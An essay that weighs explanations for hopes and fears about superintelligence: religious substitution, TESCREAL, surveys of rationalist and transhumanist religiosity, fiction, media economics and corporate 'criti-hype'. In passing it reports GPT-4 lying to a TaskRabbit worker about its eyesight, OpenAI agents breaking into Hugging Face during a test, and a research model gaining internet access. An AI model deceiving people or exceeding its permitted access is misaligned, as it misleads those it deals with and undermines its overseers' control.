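Greg Epstein, who wrote *Tech Agnostic*, is a humanist chaplain at Harvard, so his work is based on the idea that people without a religion may still want some of what clergy provide. He told Religion News Service that the futurist ideologies are "incredibly religious" and have more influence than most of the world's religions. He compares the quarrels among them to skirmishes between denominations, and says that each side wants to convert everyone else. But Epstein is mostly describing how believers behave, and people can become zealous for many reasons besides losing a faith.

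Many people who leave organised religion keep some of its beliefs. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) focuses on 22 countries, and in every one of them at least a fifth of religiously unaffiliated adults believe in life after death, according to ThePrint's *Religious ‘nones’ on rise, many believe in afterlife* (2025). Those who already believe in an afterlife may not need to look to technology for one.

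The mechanism also explains hope better than fear, because the expectation of extinction offers purpose, comrades and urgency, but no comfort about death. A few of the new ideas are even more frightening than extinction. *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025) describes Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the web forum LessWrong in which a future superintelligence, convinced that its own creation was best for humanity, forever tortures simulated copies of everyone who failed to help create it. The paper compares this with Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is prudent because the stakes are infinite. The comparison is fair, and the Basilisk is plainly a kind of hell. But someone who misses the comforts of religion would hardly go looking for hell, so inherited religious ideas or logical playfulness explain the Basilisk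 better than a need for religion does.

Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, draw on the American philosopher William James, who located religion in the experiences of individuals. James thought mystical experiences were hard to put into words, seemed to reveal hidden truths, soon passed and felt as if they came from outside the person. Horváth and Lovász argue that transhumanism can supply experiences of this kind, and they ask whether even an online meeting, in which people leave their bodies behind, might be an early transhumanist ritual. Counting online meetings would make the threshold for religion very low, since they are a routine part of office work. Horváth and Lovász also build on the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's research on Mormon transhumanists, who have not replaced their religion but hope for transcendence through technology while remaining Mormons.

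### TESCREAL and its critics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru turned the argument into a theory about a whole milieu. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, roughly in the order in which they appeared:

- Transhumanism, which Julian Huxley popularised as a term in 1957.
- Extropianism, a 1990s movement whose members discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets.
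- Singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity would be good and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism, which in the version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel foresees humans merging with technology and so achieving most of what religions have promised.
- Rationalism, the community around LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism, which applies a similar approach to ethics and charity.
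- Longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism that treats improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority.

Torres argues that these ideologies shaped all the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got many people in the field interested in human-level AI and was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Former OpenAI researchers, many of them with ties to effective altruism, founded its rival Anthropic with some money from backers in the same movement. Huxley was an outspoken eugenicist, and Torres and Gebru argue that the racism and contempt for disabled people in eugenics persist throughout the bundle.

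Torres calls TESCREAL a "secular religion" because it promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens", meaning space. Torres makes the familiar comparison with the Rapture, and also likens an AI catastrophe to the last judgment and cryonics to the resurrection of the dead.

The people their opponents call "doomers" expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, while those called "accelerationists" want companies to build it as fast as possible. Torres thinks the two groups are closely related and calls their dispute a "clash of eschatologies". In Torres's view, both want humanity's descendants to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies, but they disagree about when it will be safe to begin.

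Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL theory is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He has a point about the history, since Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would overtake people, six years before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism". Lazar added that few scholars have engaged seriously with the theory because Torres and Gebru use social media to attack people who disagree with them. Torres replied that the theory is still new, that more people are using it, and that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful and often racist movement.

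Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, calls the grouping the "TESCREAL bungle" and finds it dishonest to put the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a leading accelerationist, in one group with AI safety advocates. According to Brennan, Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as much as the internet did. Many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal in a world without scarcity. The difference is a strong objection to the religious part of the theory, because a technology with the impact of the internet could not do what God did for believers. If Brennan is right about what Andreessen expects, Andreessen may be an ordinary optimist about business who has adopted some cosmic language.

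Brennan also disputes Torres's view that people like Yudkowsky favour human extinction. Torres believes that even if the race to build superintelligence went as well as possible, new kinds of beings would push humans aside and eliminate them. Brennan answers that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met, and that an uploaded copy with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan. So the two disagree about whether a copy is the same person as the original, and therefore about whether humanity would survive if copies replaced everyone.

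Uploading can replace heaven only for people who think they would survive it, and many transhumanists don't. In *Transumanesimo e religioni*, the sociologist Campa (2026) draws on years of taking part in the movement and reports that quite a few openly atheist members find uploading too speculative or philosophically doubtful. In their informal debates, the usual objection is that the copy "would not be you". Campa also met atheist members who hoped to slow ageing but accepted, more or less calmly, that illness or an accident might still kill them.

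Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped to organise the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, is another person whose views do not fit easily with the idea that fear and hope about AI belong to a single faith. He takes the dangers of AI very seriously, but he told Fauria that the scientific case for visions like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife, and he called the race to build superintelligence a "pseudoreligious pursuit".

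Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen partly because their views overlap so much with his, just as Lutherans most dislike other kinds of Lutheran. This supports Torres's claim that the groups share a family history. But people can have common ancestors, friends and funders without having lost a religion, and only asking them would show whether they had.

### How religious these groups are

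The World Transhumanist Association asked its members about religion in 2003, 2005 and 2007. In December 2007 it sent a questionnaire to all 3,737 members with a working email address, and 760 replied. Of those, 64 percent were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular, and 31 percent were religious or spiritual. Hughes, then the association's director, compiled the results, and Campa reprints them beside the earlier ones. Writers often quote the 2005 figures instead, which were 62 percent secular and about a quarter religious or spiritual.

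The table gives results for all the main groups. Rationalists appear twice, as users of LessWrong and as readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that is popular with them.

| Group | Year | People who answered | Atheist, agnostic or otherwise not religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association | 2003 | 606 | 64% |
| World Transhumanist Association | 2005 | 586 | 62% |
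| World Transhumanist Association | 2007 | 760 | 64% |
| Transhumanists, in a survey for the Terasem Movement Foundation | 2012 | Not given | 81% |
| Effective altruists | 2022 | 3,567 | 80% |
| LessWrong users | 2022 | 186 | 91% |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | 2025 | 5,975 | 77% |

In the 2024 General Social Survey, 27 percent of American adults said they had no religion. All the groups in the table are much more secular. The table's samples consist of people who chose to answer, and some are small, but no plausible error would close a gap this wide.

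The figure for effective altruists comes from Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*. They found little change since 2019, when the share was 86 percent according to *The religion problem in AI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2024 survey, with 2,078 respondents, has no figure because the organisers save space by asking about religion, politics and diet in different years. LessWrong has long been secular. More than 83 percent of the 1,090 people who took its 2011 survey were atheists, not counting agnostics.

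The transhumanists are the least uniform group. The religious members in 2007 included Catholics, Protestants, Buddhists, Hindus, Jews, Muslims and pagans, mostly at 1 to 4 percent each. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics*, notes that Mormon transhumanists had set up their own association in Utah the year before. Between a quarter and a third of the members in these surveys were religious, and the substitution thesis does not describe them because they had not replaced their religion with transhumanism. The religious share rose between 2005 and 2007, but Campa thinks this was partly because the later questionnaire offered more answers.

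One of the new answers was "transhumanist", which only 1 percent of members picked as the best description of their religious or spiritual views. A defender of the thesis could say that people seldom recognise their own substitute for religion, and that Kurzweil himself took some time to concede that AI was his. Members could also give only one answer, so an atheist devoted to transhumanism might still have chosen "atheist". Still, the low figure is some evidence against the thesis, because members had the chance to name transhumanism as their religion.

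Other answers fit the thesis better. Hughes reports that in the 2005 survey, 78 percent of members would consider uploading their minds if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person, and 86 percent drew their idea of life's meaning from human responsibility and opportunity instead of divine revelation. So most members had answers to questions of death and purpose that did not involve God. But ordinary humanists also find meaning in human responsibility, and few of them expect a Singularity.

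Fewer LessWrong users have signed up for cryonics, the preservation of the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, than one would expect if they were looking for a new afterlife. Of the 172 people who answered the cryonics question in *2022 Survey Results*, a report on that year's LessWrong survey, 5 had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, and 50 did not want to. Another 43 said they would like to sign up but hadn't got round to it. The typical respondent put the chance that cryonics works at about 10 percent.

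These surveys show that most members have no religion, but the thesis also requires that they once had one, or at least grew up near one. Of the Astral Codex Ten readers in 2025, 39 percent came from a Protestant background, 27 percent from a Catholic one and 11 percent from a Jewish one. The remaining 23 percent had some other background or none. Even if everyone in that 23 percent is now an unbeliever, at least 54 percent of readers must have a Christian or Jewish background and no religion today. The equivalent figure for American adults can't be higher than 27 percent, since only 27 percent have no religion. The share of people who have moved away from a religion is therefore at least twice as high among these readers as among American adults, and on this point Torres's account fits the rationalists well.

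But a Protestant background can mean a devout upbringing or just a christening, and someone whose parents went to church only at Christmas has not lost much religion that a superintelligence could replace. The LessWrong survey also asked how religious respondents' families were. Of the 180 people who answered, about 24 percent came from families of committed believers, 31 percent from families of lukewarm believers and 36 percent from atheist or agnostic families. Most of the rest described their families as mixed.

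### Other reasons for the lack of religion

These groups consist largely of the kinds of people who tend not to be religious anyway. In the United States, young people are less religious than old people, men are less religious than women, and scientists are much less religious than the public. About 88 percent of Astral Codex Ten readers in 2025 were men, and the readers were on average twelve years younger than American adults. Half had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 percent of American adults. On LessWrong, 59 percent of those who gave a profession worked with computers, and half were 28 or younger. About nine in ten of the transhumanists surveyed in 2007 were men, and the average age was in the early thirties.

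To support the substitution thesis, a survey would have to show that people drawn to superintelligence are less religious than other people of the same age, sex, education and profession. Comparing them with the whole American public isn't enough, because demographics could explain the difference. A chess club for young male programmers with graduate degrees would probably be full of atheists too, but that wouldn't show that its members play chess to replace religion.

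Not believing in God may also make superintelligence easier to accept without creating any need for it. Hughes points out that almost all transhumanists think the mind is a product of the brain and that machines could therefore become conscious. Someone who believes that God gives each human being a soul has a reason to doubt both claims. An atheist doesn't have that reason, and can find superintelligence plausible without longing for heaven.

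In a small study that Hughes describes, William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist and transhumanist, questioned 430 people in 2005, about a hundred of them transhumanists. A third of the atheists and agnostics approved of scanning and uploading minds, compared with 10 to 20 percent of firm believers in God. This difference fits the substitution thesis, because believers already expect an afterlife. It also fits the simpler explanation, because believers are more likely to think that a scan would leave the soul behind. Still, two-thirds of the atheists and agnostics didn't approve.

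Beliefs about machines could also cause people, including those who work on AI, to lose their religion. Geoffrey Hinton told Fauria that religion "will be in trouble" if people create beings that think for themselves, because humans may stop believing that they are special and that God made them in his image. A survey that measures religious belief and beliefs about machines on the same day can't show which came first.

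Fear of AI is also far from universal among these unbelievers. In the 2025 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers, 17 percent were extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 26 percent were somewhat worried, 22 percent were neutral, and 35 percent were not very worried or not worried at all. If lacking a religion were enough to produce the fear, a readership that is 77 percent nonreligious should be more worried than this. The thesis can still be true of some readers, but its proponents need to explain why other nonreligious readers don't turn to this substitute.

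### A comparison that nobody seems to have published

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing atheists and agnostics who left the religion they grew up in with others who never had one, matching the two groups by age, sex, education and profession. Neither group believes in a soul, and both have the background that goes with unbelief, but only the first has lost a religion. If Torres's experience is typical, the first group should worry more about AI, or hope for more from it, than the second.

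In the 2025 survey, 43 percent of all readers were at least somewhat worried about existential risk from AI. If the figure were 50 percent for atheists who had left a religion and 35 percent for those who never had one, that would be good evidence that losing a religion plays some part. If it were about 43 percent for both groups, the loss would have made no difference, and the movement's lack of religion would probably be due to the kind of people who join it and their view of the mind.

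Social scientists already make comparisons of this kind about politics. Petrova (2026), in *Former Christians express more progressive political views*, reports on a study that found Americans who leave Christianity hold more liberal views than Americans who grew up without religion. The two groups can therefore differ in lasting ways, even though they would fall into the same category in a survey that covered only current religion. The researchers linked the difference to how threatening the former Christians found conservative Christian groups, not to an unmet need.

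Data already exist for comparing the views on AI of former believers and people who never had a religion. The answers of 5,500 people who agreed to share them can be downloaded free from Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). They cover religious views, religious background, education and opinion on existential risk from AI. There could be around 3,000 former believers among them and as many as 1,200 people who never had a religion, which is enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points before any matching. The questionnaire reproduced in *2022 ACX Survey Results*, which 7,341 people answered, included a question on the percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100. Alexander invited readers to analyse the 2025 answers themselves, but nobody seems to have published this comparison for either year.

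If people who left a religion worried more about AI than lifelong atheists do, losing religion might not be the cause. A person who reasoned her way out of her family's religion has shown that she will follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion. She might accept the case for worrying about AI in the same way, even if she misses nothing about church. A survey could test this by asking how devout each respondent's family was. If loss is the cause, people from committed families should show the strongest effect, since they had the most to lose. The LessWrong survey included this question, but only 43 of its respondents came from committed families, too few for a reliable answer.

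The readers of one blog are also an unusual sample. People who left a religion may come to Astral Codex Ten looking for a new worldview, while lifelong atheists may come because they already care about AI. Lifelong atheists would then be the more worried group among the readers, even if the opposite were true of atheists in general. Both questions were about danger, but Torres's case was about hope, so a survey testing it would have to ask about immortality and the Singularity as well.

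If the groups did not differ, that would count against Torres's account but not against Geraci's. If all humans are religious by nature, lifelong atheists have the same need as former believers and should be just as open to a substitute. But this makes Geraci's claim very difficult to test, because almost anything an unbeliever cares about deeply could count as the substitute. Torres's version is narrower and easier to prove wrong. The best test would follow religious teenagers for a decade or two and record whether those who lose their faith become more interested in superintelligence afterwards than those who keep it.

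## The view that films, headlines and companies produce the fear and the hope

The substitution thesis is about a small number of enthusiasts. Far more people have opinions about superintelligence but have never met a transhumanist or read LessWrong. They know about it from films, the news and interviews with the heads of AI companies. Many critics think these sources explain most of the fear and hope, and that there is no need to appeal to a lost or inherited religion.

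### Stories about machines that rebel

People imagined thinking machines long before anyone could build one. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on workshops with researchers at Cambridge, starts its history with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden servants who can think and speak. Medieval Europeans told stories of a bronze head, made by Roger Bacon or Robert Grosseteste, that could answer any question. The stories ended badly, sometimes because a terrified onlooker smashed the head, and their moral was that mortals should not have such power.

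Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the fear its modern form, though its creature is made of flesh. Victor Frankenstein promises the creature a mate but destroys her half-finished because he fears that their children could threaten the human race. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who destroyed their machines in case the machines evolved to rule them. Alan Turing mentioned Butler's novel when he made his 1951 prediction, so fiction was part of the scientific discussion almost from the beginning.

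Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company makes artificial workers on an assembly line, and they rebel and wipe out humanity. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a short leap from there to Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate people in the *Terminator* films.

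These stories also carried biblical material to people who had never read the Bible. Frankenstein's creature reads *Paradise Lost* and compares himself to Adam and to Satan. Čapek's play ends with the last human sending out two robots as a new Adam and Eve, and the *Terminator* films call their nuclear war Judgment Day. An engineer could have learned much of the plot of Revelation from films, so the religious influence Geraci describes could have reached engineers outside church. Hephaestus's servants are Greek, however, so the idea of an intelligent machine did not come from the Bible.

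Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge sorted the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, each paired with a fear, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). The difference between each hope and its fear is whether people keep control. Handing all dull work to machines frees people while they control the arrangement, but makes them useless once they lose that control. Similarly, intelligent weapons keep an army safe until they turn on it.

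In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) then surveyed 1,078 British adults about the eight ideas. They presented each idea as a separate statement, without labelling it a hope or a fear, and asked people to rate their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as excited and 1 to 3 as concerned.

| Hope | Excited | Concerned | Matching fear | Excited | Concerned |
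|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live forever | 25% | 21% | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 8% | 38% |
| Ease: computers take over everyday tasks | 29% | 13% | Obsolescence: machines replace people at work and elsewhere | 8% | 51% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | 8% | 51% |
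| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen the army | 17% | 34% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 7% | 45% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. The idea of a perfect friend, always ready to listen, worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues think respondents saw the bad outcome in the good one. The ideas that worried people most, being replaced by machines and growing apart from one another, have no counterpart in Revelation.

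The survey doesn't show that films caused any of these feelings. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say this is too few to support a conclusion. People seldom remember where they got an idea, so the influence could be much larger than 14 answers suggest. But another result is hard to explain if popular culture is to blame. Poorer and less educated respondents had heard of the uprising less often than richer ones (39 percent compared with 47), although British tabloids often illustrated AI stories with the Terminator.

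Japanese comics show intelligent machines as friends or tools more often than Western ones do, and the best-known example is Astro Boy, a robot hero who first appeared in 1952. People in Japan and South Korea are also much more positive about the idea of AI as a friend. Fiction may well be the cause, but so may the Buddhist and Shinto ideas that Geraci points to. Japan differs from the West in both its comics and its religions, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

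Films would show plenty of murderous robots even if nobody believed in them, because storytellers have their own reasons to prefer disaster. A story needs conflict, which a perfect world doesn't provide. Films are also expensive, and Lana Wachowski, who directed *The Matrix* with her sister, has complained that studios choose new films by looking at old ones.

Modern warnings, however, differ from the films. Eliezer Yudkowsky told *The Guardian* that "everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second", a scenario with no battle and no surviving hero. The films explain the metal skeletons that newspapers print beside such warnings better than they explain the warnings.

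Some critics think fiction has most affected the people who build AI. Dylan Baker, a former Google employee who is lead research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Fauria that people in the industry are often caught up in "magical fantastical thinking" based on science fiction from their formative years. Baker compared them to people who join cults when the future frightens them, except that they have billions of dollars to act on their ideas.

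### The market for bad news

In June 2023 the cover of *TIME* read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology journalism for two decades, begins the Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* with that cover. She openly opposes the "doomers" and argues that the economics of news favoured their version of the story.

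A news site funded by advertising earns more when more people open an article. People attend to threats more than to good news, so a frightening article tends to attract more readers than a reassuring one, and an editor who tracks readership learns to ask for more like it. Speed and cost also favor such articles. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has written that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources and often attract more readers. The Royal Society report describes outlets short of money using familiar images, and in Britain the usual image for AI safety was the Terminator.

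Weiss-Blatt's figures are striking but few. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* said that his piece on the worst that AI could do had five times as many readers as his piece on the best. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* site on the day it appeared. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that *The New York Times*' account of a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot was among the most-read in the paper's history. Rose's comparison is the most useful because one newspaper ran both pieces, but it covers only two articles. The Bing chatbot tried to break up the reporter's marriage, so people may have read that story for the romance rather than out of fear of AI.

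Editors also have a respectable motive for critical coverage, which is to hold companies to account. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that a reporter who praises a company's AI isn't doing that.

Some speakers are easier to quote than others. Reporters call Geoffrey Hinton the "godfather of AI", and a headline saying that the godfather fears his own creation needs no explanation. *Frankenstein* has the same plot. When Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god."

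The estimate came from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old colleague who had just resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked what qualified the two men to judge. Most assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the industry, complained that news stories centred on insiders and confined critics to a sidebar for sceptics. Her complaint about the reporting is fair, though knowing how a system works is surely some qualification for judging what it might do.

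Journalists supply some of the religious language too. Fauria's article introduces Hinton as "like a modern-day prophet". In *The Guardian*'s 2024 interview with Yudkowsky, it was the reporter who described his forecast as the "machine-wrought end of all things". A scholar who counts biblical echoes in the coverage will therefore include some that came from journalists rather than engineers.

The press also spreads hope. ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study in the *International Journal of Communication*, attributes the excitement to media spectacle and to the opportunism of "some reckless private actors". But people could also try the chatbot themselves, instead of only seeing AI in films and headlines.

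The click mechanism explains why a warning spreads once somebody has given it, but not when waves of coverage come. Those depend on something happening in the industry that editors can magnify. Newspapers wanted readers just as badly in 2021 as in 2023, yet one wave of extinction stories followed ChatGPT and another followed Coxon's resignation. Between the two, by Weiss-Blatt's own account, the mood moved from threat to opportunity.

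### Danger as advertisement

Companies provide some of the most frightening material themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a "system card", a document about the model's tests and failures. In one episode it describes, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the episode on television.

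*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) compares OpenAI's document with the transcripts. Researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The document left all this out. The article suggests that the company may have liked the scarier version because it was "the best advertising money can't buy".

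That is a guess about motive, and GPT-4 did make up the lie about its eyesight. Later incidents have needed less embellishment. According to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026 to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test.

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies it to the extinction warnings. He argues that insiders who say their product could end the human race are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the same case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales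 pitch* (2026), joking that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can "surely handle some work emails". Serazio thinks a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon was sincere in insisting that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

Other critics accuse the companies of stirring up these feelings on purpose. taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, a German essay on superintelligence as a creed, calls the doomsday forecasts mostly marketing and plays on the German words for believers (*Gläubige*) and creditors (*Gläubiger*). Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender, who sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

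AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI companies with the nuclear industry, which always played down the chance of catastrophe. Promoters of nuclear power offered hope instead, and in 1954 the chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission promised electricity "too cheap to meter".

AI differs from nuclear power in that a meltdown shows a reactor is badly made, but a machine would have to be clever to outwit its owners. The danger of superintelligence comes from the same ability that customers would pay for. This makes the promotion argument more plausible for warnings about extinction than for warnings about, say, chatbots that give wrong medical advice.

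### AI leaders as prophets

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), a team from media studies, biblical scholarship and philosophy, connect the promotion argument to the religious one. They argue that AI leaders speak like the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, mostly without knowing it. "Prophetic memory" is their name for this shared pattern, in which someone with special knowledge sees what is coming, announces doom and points to a way out. People who have never read Jeremiah still recognise the role, and the speaker gains authority from it.

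Their examples show how warnings of doom and promises of a way out support each other. A person who names the danger first and most frankly looks like the right person to deal with it. Sam Altman wrote in 2022 that people could build human-level AI, colonise space and cure all diseases. In May 2023 he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. At Davos in 2024 he said that OpenAI shared the public's nervousness but believed it could "manage through it". Elon Musk warned in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation while he was planning a rival to Microsoft's and Google's products. At the launch of Tesla's armoured-looking Cybertruck later that year, he joked that the company had "the finest in Apocalypse technology".

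The prophets suit Harari and Altman better than Revelation does, because both men, like Jonah, speak of a disaster that people can still avert.

Lagerkvist and colleagues were almost certain to find prophets, because they collected their texts partly by searching for AI together with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They acknowledge that they interpreted chosen passages and did not conduct a survey. They hear a seer's voice in Altman's "I think" and "we'll see", in an interview about whether a new product could compete with Google's search engine. They grant that this sounds commonplace but argue that what matters is who is speaking. When Harari denies being a prophet, they reply that the prophet Amos denied it too. But if claiming and denying the role both count as evidence for it, his denial is weak evidence either way.

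They also write that apocalyptic stories "seem to attract more rather than less investment". Investment did rise while the warnings grew louder, but AI systems also became far more capable in those years, which gave investors a reason to invest more regardless of the warnings.

### What the warnings cost

If companies spread the fear in order to sell, they should avoid spreading it where it would lose them money. Their paid advertising is a good place to check this, because they control every word of it. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found them full of efficiency and empowered entrepreneurs, with machines that organise book clubs and help with eulogies. His own evidence suggests that companies leave extinction out when they try to attract the public. The argument that companies use fear as promotion therefore has to be mainly about a different audience,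 investors.

Big Technology argues that the warnings are terrible marketing for investors too. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and after Coxon resigned, politicians called for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify selling shares to the public. Seymour's article argues instead that the talk of extinction has not hurt business. Neither company's shares traded publicly that September, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted. On October 26 Anthropic filed to go public, which shows only that the warnings had not deterred it.

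OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A company that only wanted to sound worried could have issued a statement and kept training. A cynic might say that the announcement made the model sound formidable, but the episode also made OpenAI look careless, which it would not want to advertise. Still, eleven days is a short pause for anyone who seriously fears extinction. AlgorithmWatch stresses that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. The 2026 pause partly counters this criticism, though OpenAI was reacting to an accident and not to the general danger.

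People who resign give up their jobs, which is a more definite loss. Hinton left Google in 2023, after more than a decade there, so that he could speak freely. Big Technology points out that a whistleblower can expect podcast appearances, book deals and offers from groups that campaign against AI, so resigning isn't pure sacrifice. But those rewards go to the person who leaves, not the company. Hubinger's case supports the critics better, because he kept his job after giving his estimate, and Seymour describes the statement as officially sanctioned.

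The promotion argument is weakest when applied to people outside the industry. Turing had no product to sell in 1951, and neither did Good in the 1960s. Hinton says he wants the public to press politicians to act, and Tegmark wants companies to abandon the race to superintelligence. Some of those who warn about AI do have a different financial interest, because institutes that study extinction depend on donations. Weiss-Blatt names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders, and says the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. A charity that raises money to prevent a disaster has a reason to keep drawing attention to it. But that money has paid for campaigns to restrain the companies.

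People also held these beliefs before there was much money in them, which counts against marketing as the origin of the fear. Geraci told Fauria that twenty years ago the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money", whereas now Altman has a "financial incentive" to say that human-level AI is close. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early contributor to the site, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a rationalist workshop in 2015, the year OpenAI began.

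Critics who agree that the fear is overblown disagree about whether it has helped the industry. AlgorithmWatch thinks talk of distant catastrophe made present harms look small, which helped companies while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology. Weiss-Blatt thinks the same talk led to strict bills and policies around the world. Any attempt to stop the Act this way failed, since the European Union passed it in 2024.

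So the charge that executives invented the fear to sell their products is wrong, but much of the promotion argument still holds, especially as an explanation of the hope. Claims that superintelligence is near and will cure every disease are easy for an executive to make and help to justify an enormous valuation. Geraci's remark about Altman was about claims of this kind, not about extinction.

Companies' financial interests also influence which dangers get discussed. A company loses less by discussing a machine that might become too powerful than by discussing copyright, pollution or the low-paid people who label its data. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that governments that write rules for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology they already have. His concern applies even if everyone involved is sincere.

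Fear of AI can also be a reason to build it. Musk and the other founders of OpenAI started it in 2015 partly because they were afraid of what Google might do with DeepMind, which it had recently bought. Seymour describes this reasoning as "the risk is the justification", meaning that if the technology is coming anyway, responsible people should build it first. Tegmark made a similar point to Fauria, calling the heads of the four big American AI companies modern-day prophets with four versions of one gospel, in which the technology is so dangerous that each of them, and nobody else, has to build it.

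## How churches and religious writers see superintelligence

Clergy, theologians and ordinary believers ask what their existing teachings about God and the end of the world imply about people who try to build a mind greater than their own. Their answers differ, partly because they start from different parts of the Bible. Pope Leo XIV compares the pursuit of AI to the building of the Tower of Babel in Genesis, while some American preachers look for AI in Revelation. A smaller group of believers welcomes AI as a means God has provided to defeat death.

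### The pope on Babel and idols

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope gives Catholics authoritative teaching on a moral or social problem. Pope Leo XIV signed his first, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on May 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Did Pope Leo’s AI encyclical give Anthropic a legitimacy boost*, Leo XIII signed his letter on workers' rights on the same date in 1891, during the Industrial Revolution.

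Pope Leo compares the pursuit of AI with the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people who share one language start building a city and a tower that reaches the heavens, and God stops them by confusing their speech and scattering them. *Wall Street Journal* columnist Tim Higgins quotes Leo's warning against "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means", which Leo calls an ancient temptation in a technical form. On this reading, the builders are at fault for their motives, even if their machines never become very clever.

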